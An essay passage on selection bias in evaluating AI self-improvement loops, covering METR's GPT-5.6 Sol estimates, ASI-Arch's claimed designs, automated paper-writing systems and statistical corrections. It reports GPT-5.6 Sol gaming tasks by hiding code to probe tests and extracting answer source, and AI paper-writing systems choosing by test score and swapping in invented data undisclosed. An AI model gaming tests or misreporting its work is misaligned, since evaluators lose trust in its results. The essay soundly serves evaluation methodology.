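A choice can also depend on the data when nobody is trying to improve the result. *the garden of forking paths*, a web page summarising Rubin (2017), gives the example of a researcher who drops a question if it makes a questionnaire less consistent in the current sample. The researcher might have kept the question in another sample. A team that drops tasks with erratic scores follows a similar rule. How much this raises the false-positive rate depends on whether dropping those tasks tends to favour the new agent.

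### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating can change a result more than most reported improvements do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three such estimates for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
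|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

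None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the same credit for finding a loophole as for doing the task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

The choice also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If a self-improvement loop produced a model that cheated more than its predecessor, the same choice could determine whether the new model seemed better or worse.

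METR avoided a forking path by following its usual scoring rule and also publishing the results under the alternatives. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even with a fixed scoring rule, METR believes the choice of prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

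### 106 record designs from 1,773 experiments

A large search makes the number of comparisons easier to see. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* that their system, ASI-Arch, had discovered 106 state-of-the-art designs for linear attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to others in the text. The computation it needs normally grows with the square of the text's length, but in linear attention it grows in proportion to the length.

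The search began from DeltaNet, a human design. In each experiment, a language model rewrote the code of one of the ten best designs so far, and the system trained a small model with the new design. The new design's score was the average of its improvement in training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), its improvement on benchmarks, and another language model's rating of the design.

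| Stage | Designs trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small models (20 million parameters) | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet on loss and benchmarks |
| Larger models (340 million parameters) | about 400 | 106 called state of the art |
| Larger models, 15 times as much training text | 5 | compared with three human designs |

The revised paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, lists 105 designs and reports that about 150 were trained in the second stage. A design called SpectralContextMixer appears in the original list but not in the revised one. Its small version had a higher loss and a lower benchmark score than DeltaNet, so based on the published figures it should have failed the first stage. The original table showed the higher loss with a minus sign, as if it were an improvement.

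If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as DeltaNet, and luck affected loss and benchmarks independently, about a quarter of them (443) would pass the first stage on average. In fact, 1,350 passed. But every design was compared with the same DeltaNet result, and if that came from a single unlucky training run, most equally good designs would beat it. With one baseline run, the share of equally good designs that beat it on one measure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that a share c or more would pass on both measures is 1 − c + c ln c, which is about 3 per cent for the observed share of 76 per cent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the shared baseline makes it a more plausible explanation than the 1,350 successes might suggest.

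The number of designs that passed the second stage is weaker evidence. All the listed designs beat Gated DeltaNet, a stronger human design, on both loss and benchmarks. If 400 designs were only as good as Gated DeltaNet, about 100 would beat it on both by luck, almost as many as the paper reported. With 150 designs, about 38 would.

The size of the gains is more convincing. The 105 designs scored 1.35 points higher than Gated DeltaNet on average, and 82 of them led by at least a point. The seven benchmarks contain about 22,000 questions, so the choice of questions gives each average score a standard error of about 0.4 points. If this were the only noise, about 16 of 400 designs exactly as good as Gated DeltaNet would lead it by a point or more.

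Luck in training could add to this noise, but the results table gives one figure per design and no spread across seeds. If Gated DeltaNet's score were a point too low by chance, every design's lead over it would be a point too large. Ten more training runs of Gated DeltaNet would have shown how likely this was, using 1 to 4 per cent of the search's 20,000 processor-hours, depending on which count of second-stage designs is right.

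The ten designs with the best benchmark scores as small models led Gated DeltaNet by an average of 3.0 points at that size. As larger models they led by 1.35 points, the same as the average for all 105 designs. Their extra lead at the first stage therefore came from luck or from advantages that did not carry over to larger models. The table omits designs that failed the second stage, which may hide some of the relationship between the two scores. But the small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark, giving a standard error of about 0.8 points, so choosing the highest scorers could have inflated their lead substantially.

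In the final stage, the size of the gain depended on the baseline:

| Human design | Lead of the five chosen designs, average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 1.6 to 2.0 points |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.9 to 1.2 points |
| Mamba2 | 0.3 to 0.7 points |

The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Leaving out BoolQ, one of the eight benchmarks, would put DeltaNet slightly ahead of Gated DeltaNet, but the five new designs would still lead all three human ones.

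Descriptions of the achievement also differ. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same numbers, 105 designs from 1,773 rounds, but says only that they surpassed DeltaNet, the lowest-scoring of the three baselines. A lead over the best designs of July 2025 also does not establish a lead over GDN2, a 2026 design that a newer search, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), used as its main baseline in October 2026.

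Liu and colleagues called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research". They also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of record designs grew linearly with computing time. The number would also grow linearly if each experiment had the same chance of producing a record design, whether through merit or luck. If the search were getting better at finding designs, the number should grow faster over time.

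The revised paper adds two shorter searches, whose best scores differed by about 3 per cent. The team concludes that the trend was not due to chance in a single run. But as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best scores of repeated searches tend to be similar even when all the candidates are equally good.

*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes ASI-Arch as a fast and expensive "grad-student simulator" and dismisses the talk of superintelligence. The post carries a moderation notice about its quality, so it has little authority on its own, but the published figures support a similar view. ASI-Arch probably found designs modestly better than those it started from, but the evidence that all 106 were separate advances is much weaker.

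### When software chooses what to report

AI systems that write papers make many of these decisions themselves. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, made these choices. The task, which they invented and which the underlying language models could not have seen in training, was to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

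In both systems, a language model with access to the test scores decides which experiments to build on or report. To find out whether the scores influenced its choices, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose ten times per project with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones.

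| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original → reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% → 20.5% | 8.0% → 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% → 11.0% | 7.5% → 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% → 15.0% | 2.5% → 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation results almost half the time, because that experiment now had the best test result. A system that ignored test scores would have made much the same choices in both conditions. The published significance tests treat the 200 choices in each condition as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. This makes the evidence look more precise than it is, but the shifts are large.

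A person might also distrust an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test, but acting on that suspicion would still turn the test set into a second validation set. The reversed-score experiment shows that both systems use the test set this way, but because the scores were artificial, it cannot show by how many points their papers overstate results.

This is loop selection, but people decided to let the system's procedure see the test scores, and that decision affects every project the system runs.

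### Arbitrary choices of benchmark, metric and data

The researchers also offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets had random codes for names, so the only clue to each one's difficulty was the best existing score listed for it.

Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 trials. In 82.4 per cent of these, it picked the first four datasets on the list, even though the list's order changed each time. Without the existing scores, the figure was 79.6 per cent. Picking at random would select the first four about once in 4,800 trials. Its choices were careless but did not favour easy datasets.

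The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easier datasets when it had access to the existing scores. It chose from the easiest of five groups 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent without access. It chose before running any experiments, so this was not a forking path in Gelman and Loken's sense. Easier datasets would raise its absolute scores, but the existing scores it had to beat were also higher.

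For the test of metrics, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to variety in shape and the other to variety in colour. They altered the test data so that one measure came out lower than the other. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

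The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the flattering metric. But if the order of two items in the instructions can change what a paper reports, a person could try both orders and keep the better paper, and readers couldn't tell from the paper that this had happened.

Neither system used the test data while training its models. The researchers checked this by making 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels wrong, so that a model trained without those labels could not score much above 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97 and 100 per cent in four of 20 runs. The researchers traced these scores to smaller or invented datasets that the system had used in place of the one provided. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change, so readers would have assumed the scores were for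 the original data.

### What an auditor can detect

The researchers then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find four kinds of fault in the systems' papers. For each kind, they prepared 200 projects, half of them faulty, and they added some of the faults by hand. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every experiment.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
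|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better overall than guessing when it had only the paper. It detected selection by test score in 32 per cent of the affected projects, compared with 67 per cent when it also had the logs and code. The 67 per cent figure may understate what an auditor could do, because the published instructions for detecting this fault mistakenly end with a question about data leakage.

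The researchers tested only one language model as an auditor, so human reviewers might do better or worse. Even with full records, the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, only about 22 per cent of the papers flagged for it would have it, so a person would still need to check each flagged paper against the logs.

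## Counting the selection and correcting for it

Suppose a team runs a self-improvement loop with three settings and five seeds for each, and saves 20 checkpoints from every run. That makes 15 runs and 300 checkpoints, so picking one checkpoint involves up to 8.2 bits of choice. The team scores every checkpoint on the same 600 tasks, and each score has about 2 points of noise. The starting agent solves 60 per cent of the tasks, which the team has measured often enough to treat as exact. The best checkpoint scores 68 per cent, and the team reports in its paper a gain of 8 points for $1,000, the cost of one run.

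### What the claimed gain shows by itself

The largest of 300 independent errors of this size averages 5.8 points. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the pool, so selection inflates the score by at most 5.8 points on average, and the real gain is at least about 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 4.1 points and the real gain is at least about 4. If one checkpoint is far better than all the others, nearly all of the 8 points could be real.

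Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If none of the 300 checkpoints were better than the starting agent, the best of them would reach 68 per cent about 1 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that the starting score is known precisely. If the team had scored the starting agent only once, with the same 2 points of noise, luck would produce an apparent gain of 8 points about 15 per cent of the time.

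The loop therefore probably produced a better agent, by between 2 and 8 points. Further analysis of the same scores will not narrow this range much. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), no unbiased estimator exists for the highest true average in a set of noisy candidates. Any formula that subtracts the inflation must assume something about how much the candidates' true averages differ.

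### Measuring the winner again

The team can avoid that assumption by testing the chosen checkpoint on new tasks with new seeds. It should test the starting agent on the same tasks, so that task difficulty affects both scores. If there are 2,400 new tasks and the two agents get different results on a fifth of them, the standard error of the gain is 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 points for a separate set of 2,400 tasks for each agent.

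If the new gain is 5 points, its 95 per cent interval runs from 3.2 to 6.8. The team can say that the agent is about 5 points better than the one it started with, and that the original claim was probably about 3 points too high. With 600 new tasks, the interval would have been about 7 points wide, so a fresh test no larger than the original may leave the size of the gain unclear.

The test takes 4,800 task attempts, less than 3 per cent of the 180,000 that the team used to score its 300 checkpoints. Writing the 2,400 new tasks may take far more resources than running the test. The team can also use them only once without reintroducing selection, because if it dislikes the result and tests the runner-up, it is again choosing among checkpoints by their scores.

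A team without new tasks can divide the old ones in half, choose the best checkpoint on one half, score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This is a simple form of cross-validation, and here it needs no new runs. The halves may lead to different checkpoints, so the average measures the selection method rather than a particular agent. The average also tends to be too low, because a checkpoint chosen using 300 tasks tends to be worse than one chosen using 600. The method fails if the loop used results on these tasks when rewriting the agent, since neither half is then unseen. According to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, the accuracy of each variant of cross-validation depends heavily on the problem.

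### Repeating the procedure, selection included

The fresh test shows that the agent is 5 points better, but it doesn't show how much of that gain an ordinary run would achieve. To find out, the team can take the checkpoint with the highest validation score from each of the 15 runs and test them on the new tasks, which needs about a fifth as many attempts as the original scoring. If the average gain is 2 points, choosing among runs and settings accounts for the other 3.

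| Gain reported | Runs counted | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points, original score of the best checkpoint | 1 | $1,000 | $125 |
| 8 points, original score of the best checkpoint | 15 | $15,000 | $1,875 |
| 5 points, fresh score of the best checkpoint | 15 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 points, average fresh score of all runs | 1 | $1,000 | $500 |

The published agent cost 24 times as much per point as the paper implied. Someone who runs the loop once should expect to gain about 2 points for $1,000. That figure is an average over all three settings, and a user would probably choose the best one, which may do better. Five new runs with that setting would cost another $5,000 and give an unbiased estimate of its gain.

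The team has still carried out the full procedure, 15 runs followed by a choice, only once. Another batch might end with a gain of 3 points or 7. Measuring the method rather than a single result means repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, seed and checkpoint. Four more batches would cost $60,000. If people make any of the choices, a different team should run the new batches, because the original team remembers which setting did best.

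### Expected-best curves

Another approach takes less compute because it uses the runs the team already has. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, so that readers can see what score to expect from fewer trials.

Suppose a team has made B trials and sorted their scores from lowest to highest. Imagine drawing n of these scores at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The chance that all n draws are among the lowest i scores is (i/B)ⁿ, so the chance that score number i is the best one drawn is

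(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ.

Multiplying each score by this chance and adding up the results gives the expected best of n.

In this example, a steady baseline scored 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 in five trials, and an erratic loop scored 46, 50, 55, 61 and 68. The values in the last two columns come from a variant of the formula for sampling without replacement.

| Trials | Baseline | Loop | Baseline, without putting back | Loop, without putting back |
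|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 62.0 | 68.0 |

The baseline is better for someone who can run only one trial, but the loop is better with three trials. Readers would miss this if a paper reported only the best scores, 68 and 62.

Card and colleagues found such a reversal when they tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. The best neural network scored 40.5 per cent on validation data, and the best logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 39.8. But with up to about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score.

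The curve can also help estimate the size of a search that a paper does not report. Card and colleagues tuned BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, because its original paper had reported no tuning budget. They needed 55 trials, which took 18 days on one graphics processor, before the expected best score matched the published one. The original team may have needed fewer trials if experience led it to good settings, so this is a rough estimate of the work required.

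The method treats trials as independent draws, which fits complete runs with new seeds or randomly chosen settings, but not successive rounds of one self-improvement run or settings that a person picked after seeing earlier scores. It also does not estimate results for budgets larger than the one the team used.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original formula gives values that are too low on average, because it can draw the same score several times, which leaves fewer chances to draw the highest. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the average curve ranked the worse of two methods first. They also found that, for the best of 20 trials, 95 per cent intervals from resampling the same 50 trials contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. They proposed the variant that draws scores without putting them back,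 which is right on average.

The five researchers who had proposed the curve accepted the proof but defended the formula in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). In a simulation with 30 trials, the formula's estimates were closer to the truth overall than the unbiased variant's, because they varied less. When the researchers drew 15 to 30 trials from a larger set of real ones, the unbiased variant picked the wrong model more often. When n equals the number of trials, that variant returns the highest score observed, so one lucky trial can decide the comparison.

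Each side is right by its own criterion. The original formula works for comparing two methods whose results vary about equally, but it underestimates methods with erratic results more than steady ones, as the bottom row of the table shows. The two formulas nearly agree when n is much smaller than the number of trials, so that part of the curve is the safest to use. If a paper lists every trial's score, readers can apply either formula.

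### Curves for test scores and single tasks

An expected-best curve drawn from validation scores still contains selection inflation. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, instead estimate the test score of the candidate that validation would pick. If both scores follow normal distributions, the expected result of choosing among n candidates is

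average test score + ρ × σ × cₙ,

where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, σ is the standard deviation of the test scores, and cₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If the runs' test scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and ρ is 0.5, picking the best of five adds 1.7 points to the average. If ρ is zero, picking adds nothing, however impressive the winning validation score looks. Bajgar and colleagues found a correlation of almost zero in some of their own experiments.

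A report should also specify whether "best of five" means the best of five complete runs or the best of five attempts at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent that solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The best of five complete runs should therefore score about 36 per cent. But if the agent makes five attempts at each task and needs only one success, it solves 52.9 per cent. A user would get 52.9 per cent only if they could reliably recognise the successful attempt. The agent solved only 15.5 per cent of tasks on every one of the five attempts.

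### Corrections for many tries

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 300 candidates and a 5 per cent limit, each candidate is tested at 0.017 per cent, which requires a lead of 3.6 standard deviations. In the team's case that is 7.2 points, so the claimed gain of 8 points passes. The correction needs no extra runs and remains valid when errors are correlated, but it is then stricter than necessary, because it counts 20 nearly identical checkpoints as 20 separate tries. It also tests only whether there was any gain and does not give a corrected estimate of its size.

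Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied the correction to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle. They used private data to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with the next nine. After the correction, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first, so the data did not support calling the top entry the best of the ten.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a search that produces many claimed improvements, such as the 106 designs of ASI-Arch. It limits the expected share of claims that are false. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share, and accepts the first k results. With p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.035 and 0.20 and a permitted share of 5 per cent, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts four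 results, while Bonferroni accepts one. The basic guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. The team also has to include every test it ran, including those with unfavourable results.

Finance has a similar problem, since an analyst can try thousands of trading strategies on one price history. Analysts often rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner with the best ratio that N worthless strategies would be expected to produce. They approximate that threshold as

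√V × [(1−γ) Φ⁻¹(1−1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1−1/(Ne))],

where V is the variance of the ratios across all attempts, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. The method then asks whether the winner exceeds the threshold by more than chance would explain, allowing for the length of the record and for returns that are not normally distributed.

For 300 attempts, the expression in brackets is 2.9. If the scores from the team's loop have a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold is 5.8 points. If their standard deviation is 3, the threshold rises to 8.7 and the claimed gain falls below it. But part of that larger spread would reflect real differences between checkpoints, so falling below the threshold would not prove that the gain was luck. The calculation needs both the number of attempts and the spread of their scores.

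### Test sets that a loop consults repeatedly

In a self-improvement loop, earlier scores influence which candidates come later, but corrections based on a simple count of candidates assume they don't. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends the count to this case. If everything learned from the test set so far fits into k bits, it can have led to at most 2ᵏ different next steps. The chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single step fixed in advance.

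For one choice among 300 candidates, this multiplier is 300, the same as Bonferroni's. For five rounds of picking the best of ten, it is 100,000, and the final result would need a lead of 4.9 standard deviations, or almost 10 points if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Even that threshold assumes that the loop receives only the identity of each winner. A loop that is also given exact scores or records of failed tasks receives many more bits.

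A team can keep the multiplier down by letting the test set reveal less. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where contestants keep adjusting their entries to the published scores. It works as follows:

1. A contestant submits an entry, and the system scores it privately.
2. If the score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the system publishes the new score, rounded.
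3. Otherwise the system repeats the previous best score.

The contestant learns nothing from small fluctuations, and requiring every new score to be better by the margin limits the number of new scores. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset margin. It requires an improvement of one standard error in a task-by-task comparison with the previous best.

They tested the Ladder with a deliberate attack. A contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard that used 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry appeared far better than chance, though it did no better than chance on the other 8,000. In theory, quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the false gain. On the Ladder, even an attack adapted to it produced only about as much bias as picking the best random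 entry.

The test on real data was less demanding because little overfitting had occurred in the photo-rating competition it used. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from that competition, and the ranking hardly changed, which shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. They suggest that contestants who check only whether a new entry is well above their previous best already behave much like the Ladder. A self-improvement loop that accepts any increase in score, however small, lacks this protection.

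The Ladder does not remove ordinary best-of-N inflation. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can avoid an error that grows with the square root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, even if contestants fix all their entries in advance. Using several accounts weakens the Ladder further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Fifteen runs that each have their own Ladder are like 15 accounts, so a team should score all the runs through a single Ladder.

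Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that compares each candidate's average score on open data with its average on hidden data. If the two differ by less than a threshold (say, one point plus random noise), Thresholdout returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, and it stops answering once it reaches that limit. The team can therefore check a very large number of candidates, provided that few of them overfit.

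The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a team wants hidden scores to stay within 5 points of the truth, sets the basic noise scale to half a point and allows ten detected cases of overfitting. The simplest bound that Dwork and colleagues prove requires 80,000 hidden tasks. Such bounds hold even for the worst possible analyst, so a smaller set may work well in practice. But agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so it is safer to leave the test set unused until the end.

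### Writing the rule down first

Preregistration means writing down and dating the analysis plan before the results exist. The team with 300 checkpoints could plan to take the checkpoint with the highest validation score, run it and the starting agent once on each of the 2,400 new tasks, count crashes and cheating as failures, and report the difference in success rates. This short plan would remove most of the analysis choices the team could otherwise make after seeing the results of the final comparison, and it takes almost no work to write.

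The practice has a short history in machine learning. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop reviewed experimental plans before the experiments took place, and Fujimura registered a plan for the evaluation runs described earlier. These examples are too few to show whether registered results in this field hold up better than others.

A team that builds a new loop can explore freely, then freeze the agent and register only the final test that will support its claim. It has good reason not to register the loop's development, because it does not know in advance which settings will fail or what its agents will do, and a plan written on the first day would commit it to poor early ideas. Leech and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call evaluation "more preregistrable than chaotic model design".

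Researchers still need to record their exploratory runs, because a plan for the final test does not show how many runs came before it. Card and colleagues cite a proposal by D. Sculley and others that researchers keep a time-stamped document of results throughout a project. The team can then change direction freely, and readers can count the attempts afterwards. Preregistration also does not make a comparison fair. A team can preregister a weak baseline, so the baseline still needs a matched budget.

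### What a report should disclose

Papers have often left out the information needed for these corrections. Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74 per cent reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10 per cent reported the number of trials and 8 per cent the range of settings searched. Bajgar and colleagues found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11 of 194 papers at ICLR 2017. Both surveys predate today's self-improvement loops, so they cannot show how common these omissions are now.

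Conference rules already cover some disclosure of unreported runs. NeurIPS required a reproducibility checklist with every submission in 2019. Under the guidelines for its 2025 checklist, papers should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs. This would show that there were unreported runs, but not how many.

For a self-improvement loop, a useful report would include:

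- the number of runs started, including pilots, failures and abandoned runs, with their total cost
- the settings tried, and how the team picked them
- the number of checkpoints or agents scored, and the tasks used to score them
- the rule that named the winner, and whether the team wrote it before or after seeing scores
- how often a person or program consulted the test set, and what it returned
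- every run's final score, so that readers can calculate the average, the spread and an expected-best curve
- fresh scores for the winner, the starting agent and the baseline on the same tasks
- the tuning budget of the baseline
- any departure from the registered plan, with the logs an auditor would need to check it.
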